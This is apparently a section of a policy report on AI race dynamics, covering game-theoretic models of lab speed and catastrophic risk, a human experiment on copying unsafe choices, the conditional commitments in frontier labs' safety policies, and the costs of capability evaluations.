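The calibration fails at still lower risks. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5–10% for catastrophe, although Gan points out that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. With a 10% risk, the last month of delay saves 0.63% of hazard when labs devote half of their computing power to capability research. This is below the 0.75% hurdle, so even labs with no prize to fight over would go faster than Gan assumed. A common rule would still slow them, because the hurdle under such a rule is only 0.25%. The saving shrinks in proportion to the hazard, and once the full-speed risk is below about 4%, labs that count only their own losses would not slow from that pace even under a common rule.

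### One lab's restraint and everyone's

Gan next held one lab at a slower pace and let its two rivals choose their best response. All the figures start from a race with a 75% risk:

| Restrained lab's share for capability research | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all slow to this level | Part of the common reduction that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
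| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab out of three achieves less than a third of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together, although its rivals also slow somewhat. The first lab to slow down reduces the risk least because each equal cut in cumulative hazard lowers the risk by more than the one before. Removing half of the hazard takes the risk from 75% to 50%, and removing the other half takes it from 50% to zero.

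By Gan's payoff formula, if only one of the three labs slows to 0.06%, it loses about a fifth of its expected value. Each rival's expected value doubles, because catastrophe is less likely and they have one fewer competitor for the prize. If all three slow to that level, each lab's expected value more than triples.

A lab loses much less from milder restraint. If it slows alone to 10%, it keeps almost the same expected value, because the greater chance of survival nearly offsets its smaller chance of winning the prize. Its rivals gain about 40%, which would still deter a lab that cares about its position relative to theirs.

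Risk also rises with the number of labs. With the same prize and the same contest, two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more labs mean more risk, although in his model each added lab brings its own computing power. If each lab also adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

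Gan's labs would slow to the coordinated pace under a common rule, or if every lab published its capability findings immediately. With immediate publication, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up everyone and endanger everyone equally. Gan offers this as an ideal case. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, private research restarts the race, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

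### Equal spending on safety without a limit on speed

A safety rule that applies to every lab can still leave them free to race. In Gan's model, all three labs must meet a higher safety share, but each chooses how much computing power to use for capability research. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. If a common rule also set the level of capability research, the risk would be 4.1%.

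Better safety research has a similar side effect. If each month of it produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% when racing labs speed up in response. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster pace offset between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

The first of these results probably exaggerates the problem. In the model, a lab can put 25% of its computing power into safety and 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers, because sales during the takeoff period do not count towards its payoff. Real labs need that revenue, so they would have more reason to take some of the computing power for safety from capability research rather than from serving customers. Even in the model, the rule on safety spending lowers the risk to 53.6%, while one lab that almost stops its research lowers it only to 57%.

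Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The accord may lower the risk by increasing safety work. Making its terms compulsory would not change either conclusion. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

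### Whether rivals follow a cautious lab

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a lab that commits to caution first. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what they call doom. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if one company can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

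In Gan's main case, the rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35%, when one lab nearly stops, but he finds that this doesn't always happen. Suppose one of three evenly matched labs drops out. Each of the other two now has about a 50% chance of the prize, and each month of speed matters slightly more in a race between two equals. But each lab also expects more than before and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes the same gain smaller in proportion to that loss. Which effect is stronger depends on how large the prize is compared with the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins.

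Gan shows that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that assured value, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. The threshold is 3 times the assured value with three labs, which is exactly the ratio in his main case, and 15 times with five labs. Rivals are therefore more likely to imitate a cautious lab when there are few competitors and the winner takes nearly everything.

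This probably explains much of the disagreement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first, and under that condition Gan's labs also follow a cautious rival. The two models also differ in how a slower lab uses the resources it frees. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, less speed means more safety, whereas Gan holds safety spending fixed and the freed computing power goes to customers. A commitment therefore achieves more in the first model, and a lab that wanted to set an example would do better to move its computing power into safety research than just to stop using it for speed.

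In both models, it is hard for a lab to make a credible commitment. In Gan's, a lab that promised to keep to the coordinated pace would gain by speeding up again, so he concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model likewise requires a commitment that rivals can believe.

They also found that above a critical number of firms, each firm still races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms invest at an expected loss.

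Competing AI developers have a selfish reason to want a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita said that industry-wide rules reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety, so companies that call for them need not be acting out of public-minded restraint. A developer can therefore ask for regulation while racing without contradicting itself.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom also depends on the number of firms. With fewer firms than the critical number, they can lower the risk, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power may then do harm. Above the critical number, the effect on risk reverses.

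### When two firms can pace each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it, so no lab can punish a rival that breaks a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment in response to each other, so restraint can sometimes last without outside enforcement.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that this knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster that rises or stays the same as the gap widens, and a disaster ends the profits of both. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β.

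The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a permanent race would be. They compare it with two cutoffs:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\alpha$$

Racing exceeds the safe speed by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by the first amount. If only one firm races, its profit grows faster by the second amount, because its rival does not gain on it. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

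Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no lasting restraint is an equilibrium when they start tied. Neither firm would want a common rule either, because slowing down would cost each of them more than the danger it avoids. The public might judge differently, since the model counts only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster.

When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, which makes this an assurance game. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms can each expect 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace, and about 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it also keeps racing. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to stop it from slowing down alone.

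Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by holding back to the safe level for a while even if its rival never slows. Pacing remains an equilibrium, so the firms can restrain themselves out of self-interest.

Cooperation is thus easier when the danger is greater, when safety progresses faster, and when firms give more weight to future profits. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, so better safety research alone does not guarantee restraint.

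### Who slows down first

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up, and only the leader may slow down before then. If safety knowledge is not too far behind, the leader pauses or keeps to the safe pace, sometimes after racing a little longer, while the follower closes the gap. Then the two advance together. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would cost it too much profit and existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

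When the firms are tied, they race up to the safe level and then keep pace with it. If they are already above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless the gap exceeds a certain size, in which case they race. Restraint is therefore easier to begin before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

This equilibrium leaves a leader worse off than a rule that slows both firms from the first day, because the leader gives up its lead and then shares the market with an equal. Even if both firms want a slower pace, the leader may therefore prefer a common rule that starts immediately and preserves its position, while the follower prefers to wait until it has caught up.

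### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can see exactly how capable the other's models are. In practice, a developer may use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it, so Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and let each firm see only what its rival has deployed. A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

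A lag changes nothing in the low-hazard region, because the firms would race anyway. In the high-hazard region, pacing can survive a lag of any length. The lag matters in between, where each firm holds back only because cheating would start a permanent race. If the hazard never becomes too high, pacing lasts only if the lag is shorter than some limit.

If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the firms are above the safe level, the limit on the lag in the example is about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm could more than triple its profit if its rival stood still. With a longer lag, the profits from a hidden lead outweigh the damage from the race that follows, even though both firms would have done better by keeping their promises. The lag can thus turn an assurance game back into something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

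This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams take more risks when they know more about each other, but the two models differ in when developers can act on what they learn. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to a rival that speeds up. Information is therefore more likely to help when developers can still change course. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Firms could do this by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the company and track what they have built.

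## Adopting a measure only if rivals do

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only while each can see the other holding back. Some AI developers have put similar conditions into their published safety policies. A conditional commitment is a promise to adopt a measure if rivals do, or to adopt it unless rivals fail to. It can protect a developer from bearing a safety cost alone, but it achieves little unless the developer can find out what its rivals are doing and someone is willing to go first.

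### Copying a careless rival

Race models assume that developers respond to each other's choices. To see whether people do, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants race to develop an imaginary AI (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). In each round, both participants chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a participant forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so participants couldn't plan around a known finish.

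Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback, which could happen only to participants who won or tied the race. This chance grew with the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a participant who chose it in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, and each participant's general attitude to risk, which they measured separately, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

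The more interesting results come from post hoc analyses, so they need confirming in a new experiment. In 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest statistical models, with the other factors at their baseline. A participant's own previous choice predicted little once the models included the rival's choice and the state of the race, although people who chose unsafe development at the start tended to keep choosing it.

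The evidence for a fear of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In one of the two fullest models, when both participants had just been careful, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) in the model that leaves out first-round choices. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a careful rival, the same estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

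Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment cannot show how much difference that would make, because every pair raced under the same rules and only the maximum risk varied. The risk was also private, since an unsafe choice endangered only the winnings of the person who made it. In AI development, a catastrophe at one lab could ruin the others too, so a lab that copies a careless rival adds to a risk it already faces. People might copy less if the risk were shared, or they might decide, like the firms above Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number, that they may as well be careless too.

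To explain the copying, the researchers built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Of its four strategies, one is always safe, one is always unsafe, and two are conditional, responding to the rival's last move after either a safe or an unsafe start. When earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, "always unsafe" does best at a maximum risk of 10%, the conditional strategy that starts unsafe does best at 60%, and the one that starts safe does best at 90%. In the version that best fits the participants' behaviour, which strategies spread depends much more on chance, and no strategy is so clearly the best.

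Suppose that conditional players copy their rival's last move. If two such players make the same first move, safe or unsafe, they will both repeat it for the whole race, so the outcome depends entirely on how they start. The older and newer versions of Anthropic's safety policy differ in the same way, in their first move.

### From an emergency clause to a separate plan

Anthropic calls this policy its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first of its kind, and 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The original 2023 version tied the promise to pause to defined levels of dangerous capability, and Anthropic had to have safeguards ready for each level before a model reached it.

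Anthropic made an exception in a footnote, where it said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to stop it. Few situations would meet that description, so the pause was nearly unilateral.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in the same revision that lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor or close to causing a catastrophe. In return, Anthropic said it would invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

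As late as May 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left out this condition and described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, dropped that wording and the implied promise to pause alone. The company attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from a joint effort but nobody gains by making it alone. The total risk depends on all developers. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the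 careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, the two are nearly the same, because Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and expects them to meet the industry standard.

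Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ much more for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer should have to make a strong argument that nobody, including hostile states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is instead to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical work on AI development, examine its models for bad behaviour and publish the results with at least one outside review. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

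Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also moved security against theft by states from its own future obligations to the recommendations. The company did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

They also describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding plans for future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. Under the new one, it begins with less demanding plans and promises more only if other developers do more or if it has a clear lead. In the experiment's terms, Anthropic used to start with the safe choice and now waits for others to make it first, at least for measures it has not yet adopted.

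Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. As of December 2, 2026, the current version was 3.4, in force since July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
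|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
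| A competitor has a better measure | The measure is a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, Anthropic's term for models that pass its threshold for automated AI research. A model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would bring an 81-fold gain in a year at double speed.

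In July 2026 Anthropic changed this definition so that the threshold would not be met if the overall rate of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The change probably postpones when the promises to delay take effect, although Anthropic said it aimed to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and admitted that it had found this hard to define.

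It is not clear whether Anthropic's promises have taken effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, because one statement concerns the company's expected progress and the other a single model. But the promises also cover highly capable models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", a term the policy does not define in months.

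Anthropic's promise for the case where it leads is relatively easy to keep, because a company with a clear lead can use some of it for safety without falling behind, as the leading team does in *Racing to the Precipice*. But the promise applies only while the lead lasts. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed six months to make its model safe, the promise would not require it to hold back for the last three.

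When every competitor has strong safeguards, the promise resembles cooperation in an assurance game, because Anthropic accepts a burden once it is sure the others have accepted it too. Delay then only removes the advantage Anthropic would gain by being less careful than they are.

The promise about a better measure depends on cost as well as safety, so Anthropic does not have to copy a safeguard that would cost it much more than it costs the competitor. Under such a promise, B could decline to match the measure in the earlier two-lab example, which cost A 2 and B 12. Measures that cost every company about the same would spread, but a measure with unequal costs would need another arrangement, such as a side payment.

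None of the three situations covers the most obvious danger, in which several developers are nearly level and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot show that every competitor is careful. It may still have to copy a particular safeguard, but it has not promised to delay. Race models usually predict the most risk in close races like this one.

If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's AI systems high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If the decision relies heavily on the comparison, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve it. These requirements make going ahead more embarrassing but do not prevent it.

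Anthropic can also pause when it has not promised to. It added a statement saying so in April 2026, and by the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the policy about when Anthropic will pause.

### Lowering safeguards when a rival does

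OpenAI's conditional clause works in the opposite direction. The company's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, commits it to safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" capabilities in areas such as biological weapons. OpenAI may relax these safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It added the clause in April 2025 in response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

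The company must first confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a model. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop only 60, OpenAI could weaken its own to any level above 60, provided this adds little to the total risk. It could plausibly argue that the added risk is small, because people who want dangerous help can already get it from the rival. But if several developers reason this way, each can settle slightly above 60, and the least careful company in effect sets the standard for all of them. The total added risk could then be large, even though each developer could call its own contribution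 small.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework had singled out this clause, but it has one advantage over Anthropic's current promises. If OpenAI cannot tell how careful a rival is, it has to keep its safeguards as they are, whereas Anthropic has not promised to delay under the same uncertainty.

OpenAI may revise or drop its clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update its rules before any of its models reached this level.

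Google DeepMind had made its safeguards conditional a year before Anthropic's change, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less for society unless all relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind could cite the general state of the industry, while OpenAI has to confirm that a particular rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards.

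### The defence of Anthropic's change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, thinks a unilateral promise to pause was never a good idea. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop and promote this kind of policy. He says he wanted companies to prepare safeguards in time and to try out practices that governments could later require, and that a voluntary pause was not a main goal. METR's original proposal also advised companies to include a way out in case others rushed ahead.

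Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next capability level within two years, and the policy then seemed to require protecting the model weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much.

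This gave the company a reason to avoid concluding that its models were dangerous. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may halt the business, its assessors are under pressure to find that it has not. Without the threat of a halt, Anthropic can more easily admit that a risk is high, but also more easily go ahead despite it.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. He expected it to make the company look alarmist and to help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a careful competitor, even though it would prefer a rule that bound them both. The comparison fails only if those companies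 would refuse even a common rule, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when the danger is low enough.

Some of Karnofsky's objections would apply even if every developer had to bear the same costs. He wants safety policies to achieve as much as possible relative to the harm they do to the business, and thinks that measures with large costs and modest benefits lead to a backlash. These objections concern absolute cost, whereas Anthropic's official explanation stresses the relative cost of pausing alone. If Karnofsky's reasons also weighed heavily in the decision, a law that bound every developer might not be enough to make Anthropic accept the safeguards it stopped promising.

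A common rule could lower the absolute cost of some measures. Anthropic recommends basing a developer's level of security on the strongest likely thief who is not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to guard against each other. As more companies and states join, fewer capable thieves remain outside, and each member may be able to spend less on security.

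Williams and Freund, who give their own views and not GovAI's, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in exchange. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

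They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, while an actual pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They think a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead will not have the same effect.

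Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as their excuse, without adding the new reports and goals that came with Anthropic's change. They argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky had said that sufficient regulation did not look likely, but Williams and Freund think the company's efforts fall short of what its own reasoning requires. They suggest promises that it could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Such promises would be only a small burden, so a company would hardly need its rivals to match them.

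### Who goes first

Two labs may honestly promise to adopt a safety measure if the other does, yet never adopt it. In the prisoner's dilemma between labs A and B, each got 45 if both adopted the measure, 40 if neither did, 22 for adopting alone and 63 for skipping alone. Suppose each lab binds itself to adopt the measure exactly when the other does. Neither can then end up with 22 or 63, so neither has to fear adopting alone or is tempted to cheat. But the labs also keep their promises if both skip the measure, so each can truthfully say it is ready to adopt and wait indefinitely for the other.

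One option is for a lab to adopt the measure temporarily and drop it if its rival does not follow. Suppose the payoffs in the example accrue evenly over two years, and Lab A adopts the measure for one month, then drops it if B has not adopted it. That month lowers A's payoff by 18/24, or 0.75, compared with a month in which neither lab adopts. If B follows, A gains 5 × 23/24, or about 4.8, over the remaining 23 months. The trial is worthwhile if A thinks there is at least a 16% chance that B will follow, whereas adopting unconditionally for the full two years would leave A worse off than not adopting, whatever B did.

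This calculation assumes that A can win back its customers when the trial ends, that a month's delay will not lose it the race, and that B will keep its word after adopting. Even so, a developer risks fairly little by testing its rivals' willingness when it can see their response quickly and reverse its own decision. A measure like extra monitoring suits such a test better than a halt in training, because a company can switch monitoring off but cannot recover the weeks lost to a halt.

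Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about going first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on the others to adopt them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after hearing this from a few people, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice, and that customers and the press can have a similar effect.

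If Amodei is right, a company that acts alone loses less ground to its rivals than race models suggest, because its care attracts staff and customers that careless companies lose. His evidence comes from his own experience of recruiting, though, and he does not say which practices spread this way or what they cost. Talented applicants may well persuade a rival to publish better safety reports, but probably not to give up three months of a lead. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

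In his one recent example, Anthropic committed by itself to letting outside evaluators work within the company with access like that of employees, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his theory, but the same public debate could have produced both. OpenAI appears to rely less on setting an example. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes to pace AI development through collective action by the leading labs, together with government measures that change the labs' incentives.

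### Evidence about rivals

A developer that wants to match its rivals' safety measures has to know what those measures are. It can test the models they sell, but not the ones they use only internally or are still training, and it can rarely check how well they guard their weights. Karnofsky gave this as a reason for keeping Anthropic's promises about competitors modest. He did not want the company to have to pause whenever it lacked proof that the others were being careful, because that could force it to take a very costly step that nobody thought was a good idea. He saw the promises in the appendix as a signal of intent and did not think they would solve the coordination problem.

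The difficulty grows with the number of competitors. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals takes effect only if every developer that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic has strong evidence of this. Suppose that all of them are careful, and that Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of confirming this for each one. It would then have a 49% chance of confirming that all are careful if there are two rivals, and a 24% chance if there are four. A single secretive developer can prevent the promise from taking effect, even if its safeguards are excellent.

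Developers also judge their own safety arguments, so they can disagree about whether a rival has made a strong one. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough, ideally under national laws that use similar standards of evidence. Until then, it publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund welcome these reports but note that the company sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out.

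Outside review would give rivals better evidence than Anthropic's own account. Anthropic requires an outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see nearly everything, have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements with it. But Anthropic can open only its own records to them. Its promise to match careful rivals depends on evidence that those rivals would have to provide, and the appendix includes no deadline or reward for providing it.

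## Costs in compute and performance: testing and safeguards

Conditional promises like these depend on tests of what models can do, and the tests take money, staff and time. If a model proves dangerous, the safeguards add computing costs and make it refuse some harmless requests.

### Why capability tests are expensive

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind one such measurement. Evaluators first connect the model to software that gives it tools, then adjust the set-up on practice tasks to remove failures that don't reflect the model's ability. If they do too little of this step, which they call elicitation, the model will look weaker and safer than it is. They then run every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The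 runs should take a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks for comparison. Its capacity is limited, so it does not evaluate every model release.

Evaluators repeat runs because one result may be luck. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time in single runs may manage only 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Business customers care about the second number. An attacker may need only one success, so safety testers have to make many attempts to find rare successes.

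The attempts also have to be long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised the limit on the number of tokens a model could use per task. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and suppliers charge by the token. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity set only after using at least 10 million tokens. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours to about 14. A tester who kept the lower limit would have underestimated that length about sevenfold. The computing power a task requires also grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, so more capable models, which have to be tested on longer tasks, cost more to test properly.

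In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of whether models can translate advanced mathematics into computer-checkable form, 45% of the runs failed, but they accounted for 62% of the spending. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000. Safety testers often hope to show that a model cannot do something, which may require paying for many long failed runs.

Testing for some dangers requires experiments with people. To find out whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, researchers can compare how volunteers perform harmless laboratory procedures with and without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls such trials expensive and time-consuming, partly because staff must observe every participant, and concludes that they are not viable for every new release. It recommends using a few large trials to develop cheaper tests.

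### What the tests cost now

In November 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for models to break into. The model succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the model's predecessor. The fastest run cost about $50.

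Other tests cost more. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research, an ability that bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Each model makes six attempts at eight tasks, with up to 40 hours on an advanced chip for each attempt. At $2.50 an hour, the chips cost up to $4,800 per model. For Claude Opus 4.8, model usage added about $190 per run, which brings the total to roughly $14,000. The table compares this with other recent figures:

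| Test | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest cyber range | One typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
| PaperBench | One agent's attempt to reproduce 20 research papers, with grading | About $9,500 |
| *AutoformBench* | 341 tasks, average per model | About $14,000 |
| *TasteVal* | 48 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 | About $14,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine sets of tasks, once each | About $40,000 |
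| The same leaderboard | Eight repetitions of everything | About $320,000 |

Falling prices have not made testing cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running one popular set of programming tasks had stayed roughly constant, and that testing some models on it cost thousands of dollars.

These figures leave out the work of building the tests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its range, with help from a security firm. If five specialists at $15,000 a month had done all the work, it would have cost $375,000. The 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra used only about $2,000 worth of tokens. The range also lost much of its value on first use, because a test that a model always passes cannot show how much more the model can do. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had gone beyond a small, weakly defended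 network as of April. METR has the same problem. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it described its newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated and said it would have to design longer ones.

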